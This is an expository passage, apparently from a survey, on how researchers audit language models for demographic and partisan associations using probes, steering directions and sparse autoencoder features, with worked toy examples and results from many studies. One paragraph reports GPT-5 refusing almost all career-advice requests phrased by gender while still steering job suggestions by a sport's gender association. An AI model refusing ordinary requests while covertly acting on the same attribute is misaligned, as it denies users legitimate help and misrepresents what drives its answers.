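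A single reading is harder to interpret reliably than a comparison between two texts. When the three models wrote essays from no assigned perspective, the average reading for each was slightly conservative. But GPT-4o, which Kim and colleagues used as a rater, judged opinion statements by the same models to be somewhat liberal. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the prompts differed. Still, the scale was learned from members of Congress, so its zero may not be neutral for an essay.

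### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe may succeed because it has learned the labels, with little help from any structure in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

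selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could learn almost any labels. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

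Even the linear probe did well on random labels because most of the test words had also appeared in training. A race probe trained on names can likewise memorize the label for "Jamal" if that name is in both the training and the test sentences, so researchers should hold out whole names and not just sentences. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti largely avoided the problem by training on explicit statements and using names only in the test. In Kim and colleagues' study, each lawmaker appeared once, and probes trained on shuffled scores reached a correlation of only about 0.15.

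*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a high score on a control task does not always come from the probe itself. Activations encode which word the model is reading, so they also contain information about that word's random label. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48% on a control task and would have ranked as the least selective, although other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity seems most useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations. It also works best for labels attached to single words, and it is less clear how to design a control task for whole sentences.

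### Labels that travel with something else

Selectivity doesn't help if the label is correlated with another property of the texts. Suppose that 80% of the Democratic texts and 20% of the Republican ones are about health care. A probe that detects only health care will predict party with 80% accuracy, even on held-out texts. Register, region and individual authors can have the same effect. For example, a probe trained on tweets by members of Congress could learn to recognize the members' favorite topics or home states instead of their party.

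*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) trained probes for race and ethnicity on medical notes that contained only indirect cues, such as a patient's language or country. In every model, the probe for White patients pointed strongly toward words connected with Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the dataset. This association was an artifact of the probe's training data, so an auditor would be wrong to report it as the model's own idea of White people.

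One useful check is to compare a probe with a classifier that doesn't use the model. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* trained probes to distinguish prompts that mention demographics in passing from prompts that subtly present them as relevant to a decision. The probes had an AUC of 0.93, but a classifier that only counted words had 0.82, about three quarters of the way from chance (0.5) to the probes' result. The gap between the two scores is better evidence about the model than the 0.93 alone, especially because the test prompts came from a different generator than the training prompts.

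### Information that a model encodes but doesn't state or use

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews these problems and the more basic problem that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Researchers train the probe separately, for a different task from the model's, and this doesn't test whether the model relies on what the probe finds. In one experiment the paper describes, probes could predict a property even from models whose training task did not require it. Only tests that change the activations, by removal or steering, can show whether a model uses the information.

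Asking the model cannot replace a probe either. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) had models guess the user's race. When Black users stated their race, LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-5.2 identified it in over 99% of cases. When the only cue was a name, LLaMA-3.1 identified it in 4.7% to 11.2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 8.6% to 35.6%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes separated names almost perfectly, though in other models. The two results are compatible because a probe's AUC depends only on the order of its scores. A model could answer "White" for every name while its activations still separated the two groups of names.

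Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found a gap between what Mistral-7B encodes and what it uses. The study covered 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each attention head, Robbani correlated the distances between the groups' activations with the distances between their answers in real surveys. For the best-matched types of group, the correlation was about 0.6 after a correction for picking the best of 1,024 heads. The correction was needed because the best head could reach 0.34 to 0.46 by chance when the labels were shuffled.

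But replacing the entire identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error. A probe on a single head came 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model did. This comparison favors the probe because it was trained on real survey answers. The probe also recovered almost none of the groups' order on individual questions. The small effect of the identity swap is stronger evidence that the model made little use of the identity information it encoded, at least for this task.

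Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that GPT-5 appears to use gender while declining to discuss it. The model refused over 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", but it answered when its instructions mentioned only a sport the user played. When the sport was associated with men, it chose a stereotypically male job over a stereotypically female one in 82.7% of cases. It did so less often when the sport was associated with women. The model may have inferred a gender from the sport, or it may link certain sports directly with certain jobs. GPT-5's weights are not public, so the researchers could not probe it.

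### Directions that read and directions that change behavior

A probe's direction can also work poorly for changing what a model does. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) found this in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, while building a display of what a Llama 2 chatbot had inferred about its user. They trained two sets of probes on the same synthetic conversations. For the reading probes, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or the same sentence with another attribute) and took the activation at the end of it. For the control probes, they took the activation at the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot answers.

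They then added each probe's direction to the activations while the chatbot answered 30 questions per attribute. They counted an attempt as successful if GPT-4 could match the two contrasting answers to the intended users.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Accuracy, control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
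| Steering success, reading probes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Steering success, control probes | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The reading probes were more accurate than the control probes on every attribute but worse at steering. The gap in steering was modest, with about 105 successes out of 120 for the reading probes and 117 for the control probes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on activations from the many different tasks users requested.

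The four invented texts suggest another reason why the two can differ. Adding the difference in means, (0, 2), to the informal Republican activation, (0, −1), gives (0, 1), which is the informal Democratic activation. Adding twice the probe's direction gives (−2, 1), which matches none of the texts, because the probe's direction also changes the entry for formality. The weights that best cancel out irrelevant variation are good for reading, but they don't describe how activations differ between the groups. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, reliably shifted models' political answers in several languages using a simple direction based on averages.

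Later studies found larger gaps between what probes can predict and what affects a model's output. In Kim and colleagues' study of Llama 2, attention heads in both the earlier and the later layers predicted ideology. Steering heads in layers 1 to 21 shifted the slant of the text (a correlation of 0.540 with the strength of the intervention), but steering those in layers 22 to 32 had almost no effect (−0.022). *Differential Dishonesty* reports that probes on a small Gemma model predicted users' race and gender from their names with 100% accuracy. The demographic direction had a cosine of only 0.30 with the shift that names caused in the model's responses. That is more than chance would explain, but the direction accounts for just 9% (0.30²) of the shift's squared length.

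A model may use information even when an attempt to steer it through that information fails. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, probes identified which task a model was performing with 100% accuracy, but replacing the activation at any one position never transferred the task. The information was spread over several positions. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* shows that successful steering can also mislead. Intervening on a set of directions could turn wrong arithmetic answers into right ones, so the directions seemed to encode the correct answer. On new problems, however, a probe could read the model's own prediction from them but did no better than chance at reading the correct answer.

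### Attributes that nobody labeled

Like a word list, a probe covers only what someone thought to test. An auditor who trains probes for race, gender and party will learn nothing about disability, however strongly the model encodes it. A probe is also limited by the categories in its labels. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's labels allow only men and women, Black and White, rich and poor. Chen and colleagues began with a non-binary category but dropped it, partly because their synthetic conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues warn that a single left–right axis can mix up different concepts, and they use several dimensions instead.

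One alternative is to train a second model to describe activations in words. Potes Velasco, Pérez Ladino and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used this method to test whether a Chinese open model infers that a user is Colombian. They trained no classifier, despite the word "Probing" in the title. They wrote 15 scenarios in Spanish and English: five named something unmistakably Colombian, five contained one subtle cue and five had no cue. The tool described the activation at the end of each quarter of each prompt, and another model checked the descriptions for nationalities.

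By the end of the prompt, the descriptions mentioned a nationality for 7 of 9 prompts with a subtle cue and 2 of 10 without one (p = 0.023). But the tool often invented details, such as Spain or Turkey in place of Colombia. Only one of the seven mentions was of Colombia, and there were none for the prompts without a cue. The same test for this difference gives p ≈ 0.47. Potes Velasco and colleagues call the study a pilot and its result directional. The study provides very little evidence that the model infers Colombian identity in particular.

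## How are features learned, and what is a feature's neighborhood?

Word tests and probes require someone to decide in advance which associations to look for, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small neural network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from a model's activations without labels. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these features. An auditor can start from the feature for a group or party and look at which other features are close to it.

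### Why single neurons mix meanings

Many of a model's neurons, the individual numbers that its layers compute, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to find separate ideas by examining one neuron at a time. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

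One likely cause is superposition. A model can represent more ideas than it has neurons if each idea gets its own direction, which is a combination of neurons. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the ideas interfere with one another, but this does little harm if only a few are active at once.

Bricken and colleagues also show that training can favor mixed neurons for a simpler reason. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by its own word. If the neuron is on for only one kind, the model predicts that word perfectly and gives the other three words equal probability the rest of the time. Its average loss, the penalty for bad predictions, is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so training favors the mixed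 neuron even though it is harder to interpret.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds the results. The table shows an invented dictionary of three features for activations with two entries. The activation in this example is (3, 4).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Encoder result | Feature's activation |
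|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 |
| United States | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | −2 | 0 |
| Republican Party | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 5 |

The encoder multiplies the activation by each feature's weights, entry by entry, adds the products, and replaces negative results with zero. The decoder then calculates 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which reconstructs the activation exactly. Real encoders and decoders also add learned constants.

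The first two features could have done the same, since 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) is also (3, 4). What decides between the two solutions is the SAE's training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is how active feature i is, and dᵢ is its direction. The first term is the reconstruction error, which is zero for both solutions. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with feature activity. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the single feature and 0.7 for the pair, so training favors the single feature. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because otherwise the SAE could reduce it by using tiny activations and very long directions.

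The L1 penalty also makes features look slightly weaker than they are. In the example, reducing 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but saves 0.005 in penalty. A TopK SAE avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K most active features for each activation. The idea comes from Makhzani and Frey's *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014), and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied it to language models, including GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). An SAE needs some constraint that keeps most features inactive. In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), a study of partisan tweets, the ordinary SAEs reconstructed activations well, but on average more than 27,000 of their 32,768 features were active, so the researchers switched to TopK.

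The largest early test was on Claude 3 Sonnet, a chat model from Anthropic. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on its middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. An audit of features alone misses anything in the unexplained part.

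An idea can also be present without having a feature of its own. If the toy dictionary lacked its third entry, "political party" and "United States" would still reconstruct (3, 4) together. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. They also found that rarer ideas needed larger dictionaries. An audit may therefore have no feature to start from. Tripathy and Buckmann found no race feature in the dictionaries for their mortgage model, possibly because the information was spread over many features.

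### Labels from activating texts

A newly learned feature has a number and a direction, but no label. To label it, researchers collect texts in which it is active and ask a language model what the texts have in common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) used Llama 3.1 70B, giving it 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activation strengths listed. Because the passages are short, this method is likely to miss features that depend on longer contexts.

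Researchers then check the label by having a language model decide which of a new set of texts match it and comparing its answers with the feature's real activations. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features they had picked for their clear meanings. Strong activations matched the labels well, but weaker ones were less specific. For example, the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active for other bridges and monuments. Weak activations may matter in a bias audit, because the researchers found that strong activations of hateful features tend to come from blatant racism and weaker ones sometimes come from subtler discrimination.

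The opposite check, whether a feature is active every time its idea appears, proved harder. Labels also depend on which model writes them. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing feature dictionaries, shows two labels for one Llama feature. One model labeled it "republican party", and another described it as formal names and titles in political organizations, such as "National Committee" and "Chairman". An auditor studying Republicans would want to start from this feature only if the first label is right.

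### Features with similar directions

A feature's neighborhood usually means the features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to its own. In the toy dictionary, "Republican Party" has a cosine of 0.8 with "United States" and 0.6 with "political party", while those two have a cosine of 0 with each other.

Templeton and colleagues surveyed neighborhoods of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were farther still. The neighborhood of an immunology feature had clusters for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines and other techniques. It also had a cluster for legal and social immunity, well away from the others.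 That cluster may be there because of a shared word or a shared idea of protection. We can't determine which from the angles alone, just as an auditor can't determine from angles alone why a trait is near a political party.

The neighborhood also depends on the size of the dictionary. The smallest of the three SAEs had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones, a pattern called feature splitting. In a large dictionary, the nearest neighbors of a group's feature may all be more specific features for the same group, and anything more revealing may be farther down the list. Splitting can also follow word forms. In a small dictionary for an early layer of GPT-2, Neuronpedia lists one feature that mainly promotes the word "Democrats", another for "Democratic" and a third for "Democrat". An auditor should combine all three before comparing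 the party with its rival.

The cosine at which two features count as close varies between dictionaries, so it makes more sense to compare a suspicious pair with typical pairs in the same dictionary than to apply a cutoff from another one. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so even a modest cosine can be well above chance. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that features in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, were much closer to their nearest neighbors than chance would predict, but only 10 to 100 features in some of these dictionaries had a neighbor with a cosine above 0.97.

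### Features that are active together

Two features with quite different directions can still be active in the same texts. Suppose that a feature for a party is active in 100 of 1,000 documents and a feature for crime in 50. If they were unrelated, we would expect both in about 5 documents. If both are active in 20, the normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is

NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))] / −ln p(i, j) = ln 4 / −ln 0.02 ≈ 0.35

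where p(i) and p(j) are the shares of documents with each feature, and p(i, j) is the share with both. A score of 0 means that the features are unrelated, and 1 means that they always appear together.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used a related measure to cluster a whole dictionary of features. It linked the top 1% of feature pairs, then used an algorithm to find 814 densely connected groups. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that features active in the same documents also tend to point in similar directions. For example, features for math and code form their own region. This doesn't always hold, so an auditor should check both which features are active together and which have similar directions.

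Features that are active together show which ideas share a context, but the result depends heavily on the texts. If the documents come from a month when a party was in a corruption scandal, its feature will appear with crime features even if the model has no lasting association between them. The size of the window of text in which features count as active together also matters, because a long document can mention a party and a crime in unrelated paragraphs.

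### Contexts that activate the same feature

A single feature can also contain an association if it is active both for a group and for a trait. A list of the feature's neighbors may not show the link, but the range of texts that activate it will. Templeton and colleagues wrote test cases to explore this range for a feature that represents errors in code. It was active for a misspelled variable, division by zero and similar bugs in three programming languages, but not for spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

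Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, applied this idea to religion. They gave five models short sentences such as "This is the Quran", recorded the 20 most active features for each, and counted how many each religion shared with sentences about terrorism. Islam shared the most in every model. In Gemma-2-2B it shared 45 features and the other four religions shared 36 or 37 each, so most of the overlap probably comes from the simple sentence format and other generic content. Islam shared about eight more features than the others in that model, and only one or two more in Llama-3.1-8B.

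For their second measure, they searched for words about crime in the texts that most activated each religion's features. The results were less consistent, with Islam having the highest share in the three Gemma models and Hinduism in GPT-2 and Llama. The consistent ranking on the first measure is some evidence of an association with Islam, but the small counts make its strength hard to judge.

### Features that push the same output

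Features can also belong together because they make the same answer more likely. One way to find such a group is attribution, which estimates how much a feature contributes to the model's preference for one word over another:

attribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how much the preference changes when each entry of the activation changes slightly. A slower but more direct method is ablation, in which researchers remove each feature and run the model again.

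Templeton and colleagues tried both on a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five features that contributed most to the model favoring "Sacramento" over "Albany" were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active, so a list of the most active features would have missed it. When the sentence asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The researchers describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

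The neighborhood of features with similar effects on the output comes closest to what an auditor wants to know, but it is the least stable. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared how each removal changed the next-word scores. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features for tasks like copying a word, but even the effects of fact features usually spread over several directions. Some features may also be better at detecting a pattern than at changing the output, a distinction that *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) uses to explain why steering with features often fails. An auditor therefore can't assume that two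 features that both push toward refusing one loan application will do the same on another.

### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues found many features for racism, sexism, hatred and slurs. When they set one of these features to 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between writing racist text and attacking itself for it. They caution that this doesn't mean the model would write such things in normal use.

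A subtler feature was active on text about gender gaps in professions, such as a remark that most nurses are women. When the researchers forced it on, the model continued a sentence about a nurse with female pronouns and commented on the history of the profession. A model also has to represent gender gaps to discuss or criticize them, so this feature does not by itself show a stereotype. Better evidence of an association would be a gender feature that is close to the feature for nurses, or is active along with it in texts that don't mention gender.

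### Tools released since 2024

Anthropic did not publish Claude's weights, so outsiders could browse the features but could not repeat the experiments. Since then, researchers have released dictionaries for open models, including Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1. Neuronpedia hosts both. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) added dictionaries for the newer Gemma 3 models. Some of these dictionaries are transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but use one layer's activations to construct the output of a later layer. Researchers have also built natural language autoencoders, the kind of tool that Potes Velasco and colleagues used to look for inferences about nationality.

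Enthusiasm for SAEs has been uneven. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple methods or no better. One covered 113 tasks, and a classifier trained on SAE features did not outperform one trained directly on the activations in any of the settings tested. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by lowering the priority of SAE research, though the company still released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025.

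### An audit of party features

A Neuronpedia page gives a feature's label, the features in the same dictionary with the most similar directions, and the words whose scores the feature raises or lowers most. The word scores come from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output vector for each word. This skips the layers between the feature and the output, so the scores are a better guide to the effects of features near the end of a model.

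An auditor who wants to know what Llama-3.1-8B links with American parties could reasonably start with feature 5262, found by searching the model's layer-24 dictionary. Neuronpedia labels this feature "political affiliations and roles within electoral contexts". The label names no party, but the words the feature raises most are "Republican" (0.53) and "Republicans" (0.51), followed by "Democrats" (0.40) and "GOP" (0.38). It seems to be a feature for the two main parties, with some tilt toward the Republicans.

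The auditor then checks whether the meaning of "party" is enough to explain each nearby feature. For example, feature 16641 in the same dictionary, which Neuronpedia labels as mentions of parties and their leadership, raises "party", "leadership", "leader" and "whip". Parties have leaders and whips by definition, so this is ordinary relatedness and the auditor doesn't need to flag it. A link to a rival party doesn't need a flag either. In Gemma-2-9B, the feature that Neuronpedia labels as the Republican Party also raises "Democrats" (0.54), presumably because people tend to discuss the two together.

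Policies are harder to classify. A link between a party and tax cuts may reflect the party's program, which the auditor can check. The program doesn't explain a link with dishonesty, low intelligence or violence, so such a link is worth flagging, particularly if the other party's feature has no similar neighbor.

Labels alone can be misleading. Neuronpedia labels feature 233 in layer 28 "references to political figures and their actions or statements", which is neutral, but the feature raises "Democratic" (0.48) and "progressive" (0.43) and lowers "conservatism" (−0.31) and "GOP" (−0.25). If its activating texts are all about Democrats, the label is too vague. If they are about politicians of both parties, the feature links politicians in general with one party, and the auditor should flag it.

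Some apparent links are probably noise. In a Gemma-3-27B dictionary, Neuronpedia has a feature labeled "democrats and Republicans", and the word it raises most is "LGBT", with a score of 0.26. The meaning of the two party names doesn't explain that link, but it may not reflect a real association either, because the next two words, "álgebra" and "BoxFit", score 0.25 each. For a party-affiliation feature in an older Gemma model, the words Neuronpedia lists, such as "tenda" and "optik", have nothing to do with politics. The auditor should keep a link like the one to "LGBT" only if it also appears in the activating texts or in another kind of neighborhood. Even then it is only a candidate, because none of these steps tests whether the model uses the link in a decision.

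### Finding associations that nobody named

In this audit, the auditor chose the party but not the traits. A word test would have needed a list of traits, and a probe would have needed labeled examples of each. Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains the mixed record of SAEs. Simple methods do better when the concept is known, but they can't list concepts nobody has thought of. SAEs trained on speeches in Congress, for example, produced features for tax cuts for the wealthy, complaints about inaction by Congress, and people named Katie or Kathryn. An auditor has to sort through irrelevant features like the last one.

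In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) tested the approach on a model whose training data they knew completely. They trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës, then trained a TopK SAE with K = 50 on each of its eight layers. They ran 665 short prompts through the model, each labeled with one or more of eleven concepts, such as marriage, wealth and duty. They matched each feature to the concept it detected best and, where there was one, the second best. They counted a feature with two concepts as a link between them.

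Gender, family and marriage formed the core of the network in every layer. By the last layer, marriage was also strongly linked to wealth and society but only weakly to love. The SAEs were not trained to find this pattern, but it fits the novels, in which characters often marry for money and position.

The researchers chose the eleven concepts themselves, so only the links between them were left to discover. The prompts may also have created some of those links. For instance, "his wife" is labeled for marriage, women and men, so a feature that responds to it will seem to connect all three. Mahran and Simbeck also conclude that the model represents men as a more separate concept and women mostly in relation to other things. Their strongest detectors were for men, which fits that conclusion, but the share of features with no second concept was about the same for men (6 of 74) and women (10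 of 121).

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to open-ended discovery. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which features were active in each, and looked for pairs with a high NPMI but dissimilar labels. The second condition removes pairs like "dog" and "pet", which automates the auditor's check for links explained by meaning alone. To test the method, they hid ten generated texts among 990 ordinary ones. The hidden texts combined Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The method recovered all three combinations. A language model that read the same documents and listed correlations found them only some of the time, depending on document order.

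They then applied the method to 5,000 internet comments without naming any group. Features for offensive language were active together with features for race, gender and religion, and a separate check by a language model confirmed most of these broader links. This is good evidence that the method can find social associations that nobody specified. But the result is evidence more about the comments than about Llama, which was used only to process them. To study a chatbot, an auditor would run the method on the chatbot's own answers.

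The filter could also hide the associations a bias audit is meant to find. It uses a text embedding to measure how similar two labels are, and embeddings contain social associations too. If the embedding places "Muslims" close to "terrorism", the filter may discard that pair as obvious. About 4,000 of the dictionary's 65,536 features also had no description. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained the dictionary, had removed many harmful features.

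## When do learned features show associations that are not there, or miss ones that are?

A list of the features near a group or party can include links the model doesn't have and leave out links it does have. False links are easier to study than missing ones, because researchers can run the same tools on a network that has learned nothing and count the links they find.

### Readable features from random networks

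In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on both the original and the random networks. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well the labels predicted where the features were active. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were close. Scores were near chance only in a control where every token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

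The control suggests why random networks do so well. In a random network, a word still starts from the same vector every time it appears, so an SAE can learn a feature for it. One feature from a random version of the largest model was active on "Christian" both in text about Hans Christian Andersen and in text about Christian leaders. An auditor could mistake it for a religion feature, although the network had learned nothing about religion.

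Sparse structure in a layer's input can survive random weights. Suppose an activation x is a weighted sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of strengths that are mostly zero. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE can find the same sparse pattern. Real layers are not purely linear, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that such structure can survive nonlinear layers too.

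One difference was that features from the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those from random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 if all of a feature's activation falls on one token and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 if it falls equally on four. By this standard, a feature active on "mosque", "Ramadan" and "imam" is better evidence of something learned than one active only on "Muslim".

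Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Their dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 features. In one version the feature directions were random and fixed, and in another they could change but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The partly random dictionaries scored close to ordinary ones on label accuracy (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a known concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

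A direction that meets the 0.8 limit can still change substantially during training. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, it can have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to its starting point. Dictionaries with completely fixed directions were clearly worse at reconstruction. One explained 58% of the variance, compared with 85% for its ordinary counterpart. But even with fixed random directions, the best single feature could detect concepts with 70% accuracy, the same as in an ordinary dictionary. The angles between these features are random, so their neighborhoods are meaningless. Good scores for individual features are therefore no evidence that the neighborhoods are real.

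### Chance hits among thousands of features

Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. Suppose that an auditor has a dictionary of 16,384 features, one of the standard Gemma Scope sizes, and tests each for a difference between texts about Democrats and texts about Republicans. If no feature really differs, a threshold of p < 0.05 still produces about

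16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819 hits

An auditor who finds 1,000 significant features should therefore expect that most of them could be chance results.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/16,384, or about 3 in a million. This keeps the probability of even one false hit below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. In a standard two-sided test, a difference has to be about 4.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2, so detecting an effect of the same size takes nearly six times as many texts.

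For exploration, it may be better to use the loose threshold and retest the hits on new texts. About 41 of the 819 false hits would pass a second test at p < 0.05, and about two would pass a third. Testing every pair of features is much harder, because 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs, and 5% of those is 6.7 million. No correction of this kind helps if the two sets of texts also differ in something else, such as writing style, because the same difference will appear in the new texts.

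### Labels that don't fit

A feature can be real and still have the wrong label. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined published dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. One feature labeled "references to coffee" was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Another feature, labeled as the word "Morocco" and related concepts, was also active on "morsel" and "morals". An auditor who trusted that label could report a link between Morocco and morality that came entirely from spelling.

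Other labels were too narrow. A feature labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences was just as active for the exposure of a photograph. A feature labeled as discussions of climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens. A raw count of shared activity would associate that feature with every group, but NPMI corrects for this.

Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. One layer had five features for coffee, with labels such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten test phrases to fit each label. The intended feature was the most active in only two of the five sets. The wine and coffee feature responded mainly to words that followed "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and not to "coffee" on its own.

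These examples were selected, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels are wrong. Some labels fitted well, including those for expressions of sadness and for coffee. The coffee feature also responded to German and Japanese text. Auditors can easily test a label by writing sentences that separate the idea from the spelling. For the Morocco feature, they could try "Rabat", which is related to Morocco but spelled differently, and "morsel", which shares only its first letters.

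Even an accurate label is weak evidence that a feature affects the output. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how accurate their labels were with how well they steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, so for a random pair of SAEs, the one with better labels was also better at steering about 65% of the time. The relationship disappeared when the researchers kept only the features that changed the model's predictions most.

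### Different dictionaries, different neighbors

An auditor's choice of dictionary can also change which features seem related. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each color and one for each shape. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination. Representing a blue square then takes one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favors the combinations.

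The same example works with parties in place of colors and issues in place of shapes. If the model's directions for parties and issues are all at right angles, the cosine between "Democrats" and "crime" is 0 in the small dictionary. The large dictionary has a separate feature for "Democrats and crime", whose cosine with the original Democrats direction is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. An auditor who looks for features close to that direction will find one about crime, although the model hasn't changed. "Republicans and crime" is just as close to the Republican direction, so comparing the two parties would show that the association is an artifact of the dictionary.

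Leask and colleagues found both missing features and combined ones in real dictionaries. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no close match in a dictionary half the size. To look for combinations, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a much larger dictionary. This second SAE split the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, fame, "German" and words starting with a capital E. An auditor could use the same technique to check whether the feature for a group contains a trait, though the second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

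Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers they started from. The SAEs shared just 30% of their features. TopK SAEs were less consistent than those trained with an L1 penalty.

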